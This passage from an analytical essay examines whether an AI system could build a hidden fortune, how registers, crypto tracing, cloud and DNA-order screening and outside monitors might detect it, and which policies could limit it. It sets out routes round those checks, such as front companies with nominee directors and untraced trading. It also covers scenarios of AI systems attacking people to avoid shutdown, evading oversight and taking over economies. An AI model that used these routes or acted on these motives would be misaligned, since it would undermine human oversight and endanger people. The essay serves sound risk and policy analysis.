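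The European Union has moved the other way, though slowly. A 2015 directive required its members to keep ownership registers (Transparency International EU, *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership*, 2026), but the EU's highest court ended general public access in 2022. Under the newest directive, journalists, researchers and campaigners who work on money laundering are presumed to have a legitimate interest in the data (Transparency International, *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*). Eleven countries, including Germany, Italy and Sweden, missed the July 2025 deadline for allowing access (Law360, 2025). Further rules on the registers were due in July 2026, and most of the directive's remaining rules in July 2027 (eucrim, *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*). A separate regulation will set uniform rules and give authorities access to linked national registers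 (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

Even a complete and accurate register might miss an AI system, because the law requires the names of individuals. If a person owned all the shares and left every decision to an AI system, the register would correctly list that person as the owner, which would still give an investigator someone to question. In the ownerless corporation that Dan-Cohen imagined, nobody would hold a 25% stake, and a register that also covered control might list only a human director who signed what the computers produced.

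### Public ledgers and the North Korean thefts

Most cryptocurrencies publish every payment without naming anyone, whereas a bank knows its customers but keeps their payments private. The public ledger lists the amount of each payment, however small, and the two addresses involved. Companies such as Chainalysis work out which addresses have the same owner and trace payments between them, often to an exchange that knows its customer's name. Chainalysis counted at least $154 billion received by illicit addresses in 2025.

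North Korea is the hardest test of this method. Chainalysis estimates that its hackers stole about $2 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025. They took roughly $1.5 billion of that in a single theft from the exchange Bybit on 21 February. Detection was very fast by normal standards. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days after the theft and listed addresses that held the money so that exchanges could refuse it.

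Almost none of the stolen money was recovered. In April, Bybit's chief executive reported that about 69% of it was still traceable, 28% had become untraceable, and less than 4% had been frozen. The frozen share would be around $54 million. A panel of United Nations experts reported in 2024 that cyberattacks brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency and helped to pay for its weapons programmes. The $2 billion is a fifth of the fortune in the example and less than 1% of the noise floor.

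Ordinary banking does better once a victim complains, because a bank can hold a payment. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to stop money that fraudsters have sent abroad. Victims reported losses of $362.6 million to it in fiscal 2025. Its partners froze half of that, and victims had recovered $95.5 million by the end of the year. The comparison somewhat overstates the banks' advantage, because few of those fraudsters had a government protecting them. Still, the difference between 50% and 4% is large, and much of it is probably due to who has the power to stop a payment.

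Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that AI agents with cryptocurrency are more dangerous than agents with bank accounts for three reasons. The first is autonomy, since generally no institution can halt or reverse an agent's payments. The second is anonymity, since an address does not reveal who controls it, or whether a person controls it at all. The third is automaticity, which comes from smart contracts, programs on the ledger that pay out by themselves when a condition is met. A stranger who would not trust an AI system to pay could trust the program instead.

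Their real cases are much milder than the dangers they describe. One agent sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. An attacker tricked another into sending away $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had begun to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. This case is the most relevant to concealed AI wealth, but the developers noticed it.

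The Bybit theft strongly supports the argument about autonomy, but it supports the one about anonymity less well because the FBI identified the thieves quickly. However, Bybit knew at once that its money was gone. If an AI system made its money by trading, nobody would report a loss, and Marino and Juels expect such trading to be inconspicuous among everyone else's. Investigators would therefore have no reason to examine any particular part of the public record, even though it would be complete.

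Marino and Juels accept that the ledgers have more points of control than enthusiasts claim. Exchanges can identify people who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and companies that issue stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025, will require issuers to be able to do this when it takes effect, by January 2027. For agents, Marino and Juels propose spending limits, wallets that require a human signature, ways to shut down smart contracts, and tests of how an agent uses cryptocurrency before anyone gives it any. These safeguards would work best when developers know that their agents have money.

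### Checks by cloud providers and chip sellers

Anyone who wants to spend money on a dangerous AI action needs a seller, so sellers can do some of the checking. Computing power seems well suited to this, because relatively few companies rent out large numbers of AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power for frontier training and report the risky ones to the government. Most customers would never reach the threshold, so the burden would be small.

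In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's executive order on AI had provisionally set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An order he had signed in 2021 still allowed the identity checks, but the department had issued no final rule by the end of 2025.

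A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million at the prices given earlier. The reporting rule would therefore have covered the most ambitious training projects that the $10 billion fortune could fund, but not the rental of a few hundred servers to run copies of an existing model. The identity checks had no minimum size but applied only to foreign customers, so a front company registered in Delaware could have rented those servers without falling under either rule.

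Rules on selling chips abroad have changed even more. In January 2025 the Biden administration published limits on how many AI chips most countries could import, with an exception for orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips. That many H100s would need almost five years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the exception left fairly little room for large training runs, but it would have allowed more than 200 eight-chip servers for running agents. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Its own January 2026 rule allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China but requires buyers to check who uses the chips remotely. That month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control foreigners' access to American chips through the cloud.

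Experience with export controls suggests that some buyers will get past such checks. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Even the lowest figure equals the 10,000-chip cluster priced earlier, and the law forbade these sales. A rental to an American company is legal, so a provider has less reason to be suspicious.

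Computing providers check customers mainly to avoid fraud and unpaid bills. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, AI models had more trouble with those checks than with renting the machines. A human director with real documents could presumably pass them. To discover an AI system behind a real company, a provider would have to ask what the computing is for and who gives the orders.

### Screening DNA orders

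Screening of synthetic DNA avoids some of these difficulties because it checks the product as well as the buyer. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens compares each order with known dangerous sequences and asks questions if it finds a match. The check doesn't depend on the order's price, which is a great advantage where a small project could be as worrying as a large one.

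Screening is mostly voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen orders and customers, and the group estimates that they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen. The rule set a minimum length of DNA to be screened, which was due to fall to a quarter of its original value in October 2026. In May 2025, before these rules had fully taken effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

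Lawmakers have since proposed to make screening compulsory, whatever the value of the order. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which two US senators introduced in January 2026, would apply to sellers whether or not their customers receive federal funding. The European Commission included similar duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025.

Two tests of screening gave very different results. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested screening programs on AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. But when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders with 38 companies in 2023, 36 of them supplied material that should have prompted a closer look.

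The two results are compatible because one test measured software and the other measured what companies did. Good software doesn't help if a company doesn't use it or doesn't investigate what it flags. Buyers can also choose suppliers that don't screen, so 80% coverage doesn't mean that 80% of dangerous orders would be screened. This is the best argument for requiring screening by law. Compulsory screening would also be one of the few checks that still worked if an AI system had unlimited money and a front company with a clean record.

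### Looking for the AI system itself

Every check so far looks for something other than an AI system, such as a criminal, an owner or a dangerous sequence. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could use public or partly public information to detect AI systems operating beyond human control. The study, which the British organisation Arcadia Impact published in June, draws on 14 interviews with experts in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety. It lists 12 observable traces and rates each by how feasible it is to detect and how much it would reveal.

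The two traces rated high for both feasibility and value are conversations published by users in which an AI system behaves deceptively or refuses to comply, and work that is far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needed. Financial records, such as procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, rate high for feasibility because many are public and go back decades, but only medium for value. Checking them is also meant to catch a different problem, in which an AI system that an institution has lawfully deployed gradually shifts the institution's spending or suppliers away from what its managers intended. A private front company would have no public procurement records to inspect.

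Bollinger and colleagues treat financial intelligence as a supplement to other evidence that an AI system has escaped and is gathering resources. Unusual cloud bills, purchases of computing power and flows of cryptocurrency could help, but none is listed separately among the 12 traces. They estimate that a very active agent might use $75 of computing a day, or about $27,000 a year. A bill of that size would hardly stand out at a cloud provider. The researchers call for separate work on the financial traces of AI agents because so little exists.

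One of their experts preferred watching internet traffic to the companies that run frontier models, and called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The expert reasoned that only a few companies can run such models, so an agent that depends on one has to contact them. This check would miss an agent running an open-weight model on its own rented servers. Some experts thought that models small enough for home computers were too weak to worry about, but a rented server can run much stronger ones.

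The ratings are based on expert judgement rather than measured detection rates, because nobody has yet confirmed a case in the wild. Several interviewees were also sceptical. A security engineer said that years of attempts to flag abnormal computer behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and a software engineer thought that trying to tell agents from people by their technical traces was futile. If that is right, investigators would do better to look for suspicious conduct, whether by an agent or a person.

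Bollinger and colleagues also want cloud and AI companies to share warning signs with independent monitors, as financial companies share signs of fraud with each other. They estimate that establishing an international monitoring body would cost about $50 million over two or three years, or 0.5% of the $10 billion fortune. Information sharing can develop slowly. A 2001 law lets American banks exchange information about suspected money laundering and terrorism, and FinCEN reports that more than 7,200 institutions had registered to do so by fiscal 2025. Only about 1.4% of that year's suspicious activity reports mentioned the arrangement.

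## Does wealth too small to show in statistics matter for safety?

Banks, registries and sellers can catch payments that would never show in GDP, but an AI system behind an ordinary-looking company might pass most of their checks. It would be reassuring if the national accounts at least ruled out a dangerous fortune. They don't, as a short argument shows:

1. The US national accounts cannot reveal a hidden flow of money much smaller than $300 billion a year.
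2. Many safety-relevant actions cost far less than that.
3. An AI system could therefore pay for such an action without visibly affecting the accounts, so the absence of a visible effect is no evidence of safety.

### Does the conclusion follow?

An observation counts against a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system secretly spent $10 billion last year. The analyst checks whether the gap between GDP and GDI moved by more than $300 billion, and it didn't. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $150 billion, the chance of seeing no such move is 95.45% without the hidden spending and 95.40% with it, even if every hidden dollar widens the gap by a dollar. The analyst's estimate should therefore fall from 10% to 9.995%.

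If the analyst suspected $500 billion of hidden spending instead, the chance of finding nothing would be only 9% if the spending were real, so finding nothing should lower the analyst's 10% estimate to about 1%. The accounts therefore provide useful evidence about gigantic fortunes but almost none about the one in the example. If the system's front companies keep honest books, their spending doesn't widen the gap, and the analyst learns nothing however much they spend.

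Growth figures are no more precise. Econbrowser's *Trump on Economic Statistics* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis's second estimate of quarterly growth differs from its first by an average of 0.47 percentage points, up or down. Because that is an annualised rate, it amounts to roughly $9 billion of a quarter's output. This routine revision, made a month after the first estimate, is nearly as large as the entire fortune.

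The argument matters to anyone who proposes to limit AI wealth, because the only records covering the whole economy would not show whether the limit was working. It doesn't establish that such a fortune exists, or even that one is likely. Someone could also fairly object that nobody uses GDP to look for rich AI systems, so the argument refutes a position that hardly anyone holds.

To conclude that a fortune of this size would be enough to cause a catastrophe, we would also have to assume that money is what would-be attackers lack. They might lack the necessary skill instead.

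A claim of intermediate strength is that money raises the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose an action can't succeed without money, and has only a 1% chance of succeeding with it because everything else must also go right. The money is far from sufficient, but raising the chance from zero to 1% would be enough to worry about if the action could kill millions of people.

### What else each action needs

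The table compares the prices with the $10 billion fortune and with the 2025 discrepancy between GDP and GDI, which FRED listed as $229.6 billion in June 2026.

| Action or benchmark | Price | Share of $10 billion | Share of the 2025 discrepancy | What limits success besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe to one insider | $42,000 | 0.0004% | 0.00002% | Few people have useful access, and some would report the offer |
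| Eight-chip server for a year | $207,000 | 0.002% | 0.00009% | The quality of the available models |
| Covert influence operation for a year | $14 million | 0.14% | 0.006% | Attention, and the weak effect of messages on behaviour |
| 1,000 employees for a year | $50 million | 0.5% | 0.02% | Supervision and secrecy |
| Contributions to Leading the Future, the larger AI super PAC network | $125 million | 1.25% | 0.05% | Opponents, voters and hostile legislators |
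| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | $207 million | 2.1% | 0.09% | Research skill and a supply of chips |
| Aum Shinrikyo's total wealth | about $1 billion | 10% | 0.4% | Practical laboratory skill |
| All registered federal lobbying in 2025 | $5.3 billion | 53% | 2.3% | Legislators' time and existing views |
| A year of Anthropic's computing at its late-2026 rate | about $40 billion | 400% | 17% | Chips that other customers have already reserved |

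The Aum figure is the group's wealth, not the price of a weapon.

The second step of the argument looks secure, because every price except the last is below 3% of the discrepancy. The premise that money is what's missing looks much weaker. A bigger budget helps with some of the obstacles in the last column, because it attracts better staff and buys more attempts, but it hardly helps with others, such as the shortage of chips and of legislators' time.

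### Thousands of people are already this rich

Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in 2025, and a billion dollars would pay for any of the first six items in the table. Criminals can be as rich. In 2019 a US court ordered the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán to forfeit $12.6 billion, an estimate of what decades of trafficking had brought in, though he never held it all at once. If lack of money were the main obstacle, someone this rich would probably have caused a catastrophe by now.

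The record puts a rough upper limit on the risk. Forbes's lists from 2006 to 2025 add up to about 36,000 billionaire-years, and none of these people is known to have used private wealth to cause a catastrophe on the scale that AI safety researchers fear. If each billionaire had a chance *r* of doing so in any year, the chance of no catastrophe in that period would be (1 − *r*)^36,000. This falls below 5% when *r* exceeds about 1 in 12,000, so the true annual risk per billionaire is probably lower than that. The record therefore shows that the risk from any one billionaire is small, but it limits the total risk less tightly, because 3,028 billionaires at that limit would cause a catastrophe about once every four years.

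Those 36,000 years also provide little evidence about a rich agent that wants something very different from what billionaires want. Billionaires do well out of the world as it is, and they and their families have to live in it, so almost all of those years involve people who had money but no motive to do serious harm. The evidence about rich agents who did have such a motive comes from a handful of cases such as Aum.

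A misaligned AI system might have a motive to attack people even without malice. In the model that Salib and Goldstein use, such a system expects people to shut it down or retrain it, and a limited attack would make that more certain. In their example, a system kills one chief executive to avoid being switched off, then faces reprisals from many more people. If it attacks at all, it therefore has reason to disempower people permanently. A billionaire in a dispute with a government can hire lawyers or move abroad, so has far less reason to risk everything.

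In Filan's interview, Salib said that the argument doesn't apply to AI systems too weak to threaten anyone, or to systems so strong that they have nothing to fear from people. But hidden wealth would matter most for systems between those extremes, because it could make them more dangerous.

A rich person who lacks expertise has to find experts, judge their work and trust them with the plan. An advanced AI system might already have much of that expertise, which would remove some of the obstacles in the table's last column, but it would still need other people's labor, chips and attention.

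### Could thousands of copies act as one?

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with billionaires is that an AI system can run many copies of itself. A thousand copies of one model might share a goal and have nobody to report it to, whereas a billionaire's 1,000 employees each have their own interests, and any of them might talk to a reporter.

Hadfield and Koh describe one way AI agents might cooperate better than people. The agents could read each other's source code before acting, while people can't inspect each other's intentions. Suppose two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each runs a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical and attacks if it isn't. Both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a program that attacks, because the other would then attack too. Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms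 learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and some evidence that the same has happened among German petrol stations.

Assadi thinks these advantages are easy to exaggerate. A neural network is much harder to read than a short program, and it doesn't fully understand itself. If several AI systems jointly build another to enforce an agreement, one of them could hide a back door in it. The systems would also still have secrets from each other and trouble binding their future selves. These objections are persuasive for rival systems with different makers, but weaker for copies of one model, which start with the same goals and abilities.

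But even copies can have conflicting interests. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) placed six initially identical AI agents in each of a series of simulated worlds. The agents earned energy by solving cybersecurity problems, lost some of it each day, and dropped out if they had none left. The researchers let them transfer energy but didn't tell them to trade or cooperate.

In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers. Thirty-four went to agents that could not have paid the next day's charge, and 32 of those were large enough to cover it. But the agents also competed for control of the work. In the six worlds where an elected agent assigned the tasks, candidates and officeholders made ten promises of access to work and kept four. The experiment shows that identical agents don't automatically behave like a single agent, but it is small, and each agent had its own balance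 to protect. Copies that shared one account would have less reason to compete, but the experiment didn't test that.

### A capable system may need less money

The prices in the table assume that the system pays for everything. A very capable AI system would supply most of its own labour and might obtain computing power without paying for it. The purchase threshold would then be lower than any price given here, and for some actions it could be zero. This is another reason to doubt that a lack of money is what prevents these actions, but it isn't reassuring, because a system with no money could be more dangerous than a rich one.

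Money would still be useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how the law could identify AI agents and hold them liable, argues that any agent needs resources, whatever its goals are. An agent that runs a vending machine, for example, needs money to buy the drinks it sells. An agent also tends to keep what it buys lawfully, because nobody is trying to take it back. A capable system would probably pay for whatever it could not do itself, for example by employing people.

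### Does it matter that the wealth is hidden?

The prices don't depend on whether the buyer's wealth is hidden. An AI-run company that openly owned $10 billion could rent the same chips and hire the same lobbyists as a hidden buyer, probably with less trouble.

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises worries about AI wealth that apply even if none of it is hidden. Superintelligent systems might together own enough to influence markets and political outcomes, or to withhold resources from people. Withholding resources doesn't appear in any list of purchases. For example, a system that legally owned most of a region's power stations could do great harm by refusing to sell electricity.

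Concealment still matters, because courts and regulators can't act on a fortune that nobody has connected with an AI system. A court can freeze an account only if it knows the account exists, and a regulator can watch what an owner buys only if it knows who the owner is.

A hidden account is also a sign that the AI system that opened it may be concealing other things. Suppose a developer discovers that its system has secretly put aside $1 million, while a competitor's system manages $1 billion under daily supervision. The first developer has more reason to be alarmed, despite the smaller sum, because its system has evaded oversight. On this view, the size of a hidden fortune is a poor guide to how seriously to take it, and a sum far too small to buy anything dangerous could still be the most useful warning available.

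### How quickly could a small fortune grow?

A fortune that is harmless today might not stay that way. If it grows at a yearly rate *g* and the owner spends nothing, the number of years it takes to multiply by 1,000 is

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

At 30% a year, $100 million grows to $100 billion in about 26 years. If it doubles every year, it takes about ten. At an ordinary 5% return it would take 142 years, so the time depends almost entirely on the rate.

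A faster-growing fortune is easier to detect, because its yearly income is larger relative to its size. Its income would equal the noise floor at a size of $6 trillion with a 5% return, $1 trillion with a 30% return, and $300 billion if it doubles each year. Even so, it could afford the $207 million training run about 32 years before reaching that size at 30% growth, or ten and a half years before if it doubles each year.

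These rates are very high for an investor. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, gained about 20% a year from 1965 to 2024. The trading firm Renaissance Technologies earned about 66% a year before fees on its Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018. But it kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because its methods worked less well with larger sums. An AI trader would probably face similar limits, since large purchases push prices up.

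A business can grow faster than a fund, but one that grows as fast as Anthropic becomes famous. Anthropic's computing bill rose about ninetyfold between 2023 and late 2026.

The owner also has to avoid discovery while the fortune grows. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone would find it (an invented figure), the fortune would have a 60% chance of staying hidden through ten years of doubling annually, and a 26% chance through 26 years of growing 30% a year. An AI system that waited could also fall further behind the leaders in AI. After five years of 30% growth, its fortune would be 3.7 times as large, but a leading training run would cost 32 times as much if costs kept doubling every year. The system might therefore prefer to spend early, which would give investigators less time to find the money.

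Growth may be a bigger concern when it is legal. Suppose AI systems openly own 0.1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows at 30% a year while everyone else's grows at 5%. They would own half of all wealth after about 32 years, perhaps without making any alarming purchases. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a forum essay, calls such a result "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their relative wealth, status and decision-making power without violence.

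Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model with a much worse outcome. Machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows how a very small population of AI systems could take over an economy through reinvestment alone, without a hidden account or an attack. It is a stark model, and real buyers would presumably notice long before consumption reached zero.

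### A cap set by the price of dangerous actions

If prices determine when wealth becomes dangerous, the obvious policy is to cap wealth below them. The main advantage of a cap is that a regulator doesn't have to predict which purchase will be dangerous or prove that an AI system intends harm. A cap also limits growth, and it covers harms that involve no purchase, such as withholding electricity.

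Judging by the table, a cap of $100 million would be too low to pay for the training run but would cover several years of a covert influence operation. A cap of $10 million would not cover even one year of the operation, though it would still allow the rental of 48 eight-chip servers. A cap low enough to rule out a $42,000 bribe would leave an AI system hardly able to run a shop. Prices can therefore justify a cap meant to prevent the largest purchases, but they are little help with the cheapest ones.

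A cap per system would also need a rule about copies, since each copy could otherwise own the full amount. The cap should cover everything under common control, so someone would have to determine which systems act together. The cap would also have to change with prices. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, the $207 million run would cost about $100 million after two years.

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* suggests a more modest step, letting AI systems spend limited amounts on a person's behalf. According to the paper, this may be the most that present law can reasonably offer. A spending limit would be easier to enforce than a cap on ownership, because the person already has a bank account and the bank can refuse payments. Like a cap, it would not restrict accounts that nobody has linked to an AI system.

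### The stake that ownership gives

A cap could be counterproductive if property gives AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein, and also Assadi, argue in different ways that it does, because a system with savings and trading partners has something to lose.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today in places where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. There is also evidence that large-scale expropriation hurts the people who do it. Assadi told Filan that after the Bolsheviks seized most factories and land, Russian industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. War and blockade must have caused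 some of that collapse, but probably not all of it.

*How to Count AIs* makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on how much AI systems resemble people. An agent needs resources to reach its goal, so whoever controls them can give it a reason to comply by credibly threatening to take them away, even if it doesn't fear punishment or want to survive.

Hidden wealth weakens this version, because nobody can threaten to seize assets they don't know about. It weakens Assadi's argument less. If a mass expropriation of people wrecked the economy, shares that an AI system held in secret would lose value along with everyone else's.

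A cap can conflict directly with the stake. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack is worth 5,000 to a system if the other side doesn't attack, and each trade is worth 3. If the law took everything the system earned above a total of 4,000, no amount of trading could be worth as much as an attack. Such a cap on lifetime earnings would also give the trading a foreseeable end, and Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in the model requires an open-ended number of rounds. A cap on savings does less damage, because a system that has reached it can spend some money and keep trading.

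In one case in the model, a much smaller stake is enough. If AI systems own nothing but the law protects them from deletion, obeying people is worth 1,500 to a system and fighting them is worth only 1,000, so it obeys. Salib and Goldstein don't recommend relying on this, because it fails if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would then have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the system from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if people leave the system alone, it does better by attacking. A small stake can therefore work only within a narrow range of payoffs, which nobody knows how to measure.

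A large stake is not reliable either, because people might be tempted to confiscate the wealth. A commenter raises this problem in *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights*, another forum discussion, and the reply is that after enough trades people would lose more from confiscation than they gained. That is true in the model, which treats humanity as one very patient player, but a government with an election next year may be much less patient, and AI systems would know it.

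The system could also lose its own reasons for peace as it grows richer. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour lost its value, AI systems could still trade with people for land or other resources, but they say this strategy would fail once those resources had changed hands. Assadi's version would fail if one system suddenly pulled far ahead of all the others. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a software-driven explosion in AI capabilities at 5 to 10%, a personal guess that is now nearly a year old.

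*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes another way abundance could weaken good behaviour. In its economic model, AI agents can either do useful work or divert computing capacity to their own ends, and diversion can cause a large loss. In one simulation, a loss cuts the next period's AI capacity by 20%. Useful AI services become scarcer, so the agents have more reason to do honest work, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. The same mechanism suggests that as AI capacity becomes plentiful, the reward for honest work shrinks and markets discipline AI agents less. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions. Households own the AI capacity in the model, so it is only indirect evidence about AI systems that own property.

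### Controls on what the money can buy

The remaining policy is to leave the wealth alone and control purchases. Its main advantage is that it works even if nobody knows the fortune exists. DNA screening, for instance, works the same way however rich the buyer is. The policy also lets an AI system accumulate savings, so it doesn't weaken the stake the way a cap does.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes controlling critical resources, which it defines as those that greatly expand what a system can do in the real world, such as computing clusters, weapons, energy controls, privileged passwords and trusted channels of communication. It also proposes restricting decisions that are hard to reverse, and a system's power to expand its own capabilities or copy itself without approval. Some of the critical resources are cheap but dangerous, so a cap on wealth would miss them.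 But they also include capital accounts, which implies that large sums of money may need controls of their own.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports a similar approach within organisations that deploy AI. A system can analyse a problem and recommend a purchase without having permission to make it, so a person or institution can check consequential purchases first. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might need licences for particular kinds of work, or might be allowed to trade only on approved platforms that allow monitoring. They also say some agents may be too dangerous to allow into markets.

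How well approval works depends on who gives it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that reviewers may be unable to assess what a system proposes, and that a harmful user can misuse a system that has very little autonomy. A system that has escaped its developer will act without approval, so only the sellers' own checks would remain.

Purchase controls suit some of the actions in the table much better than others. DNA companies and large chip providers can watch for a fairly small number of suspicious orders. But employers, advertisers and lobbyists buy enormous numbers of ordinary services, and most of what an influence campaign pays for is legal speech. To enforce a law against AI systems buying political advertisements, regulators would have to identify the AI system behind a human or corporate buyer, which hidden ownership makes difficult. Restricting all buyers would avoid this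 problem but would also limit people's speech.
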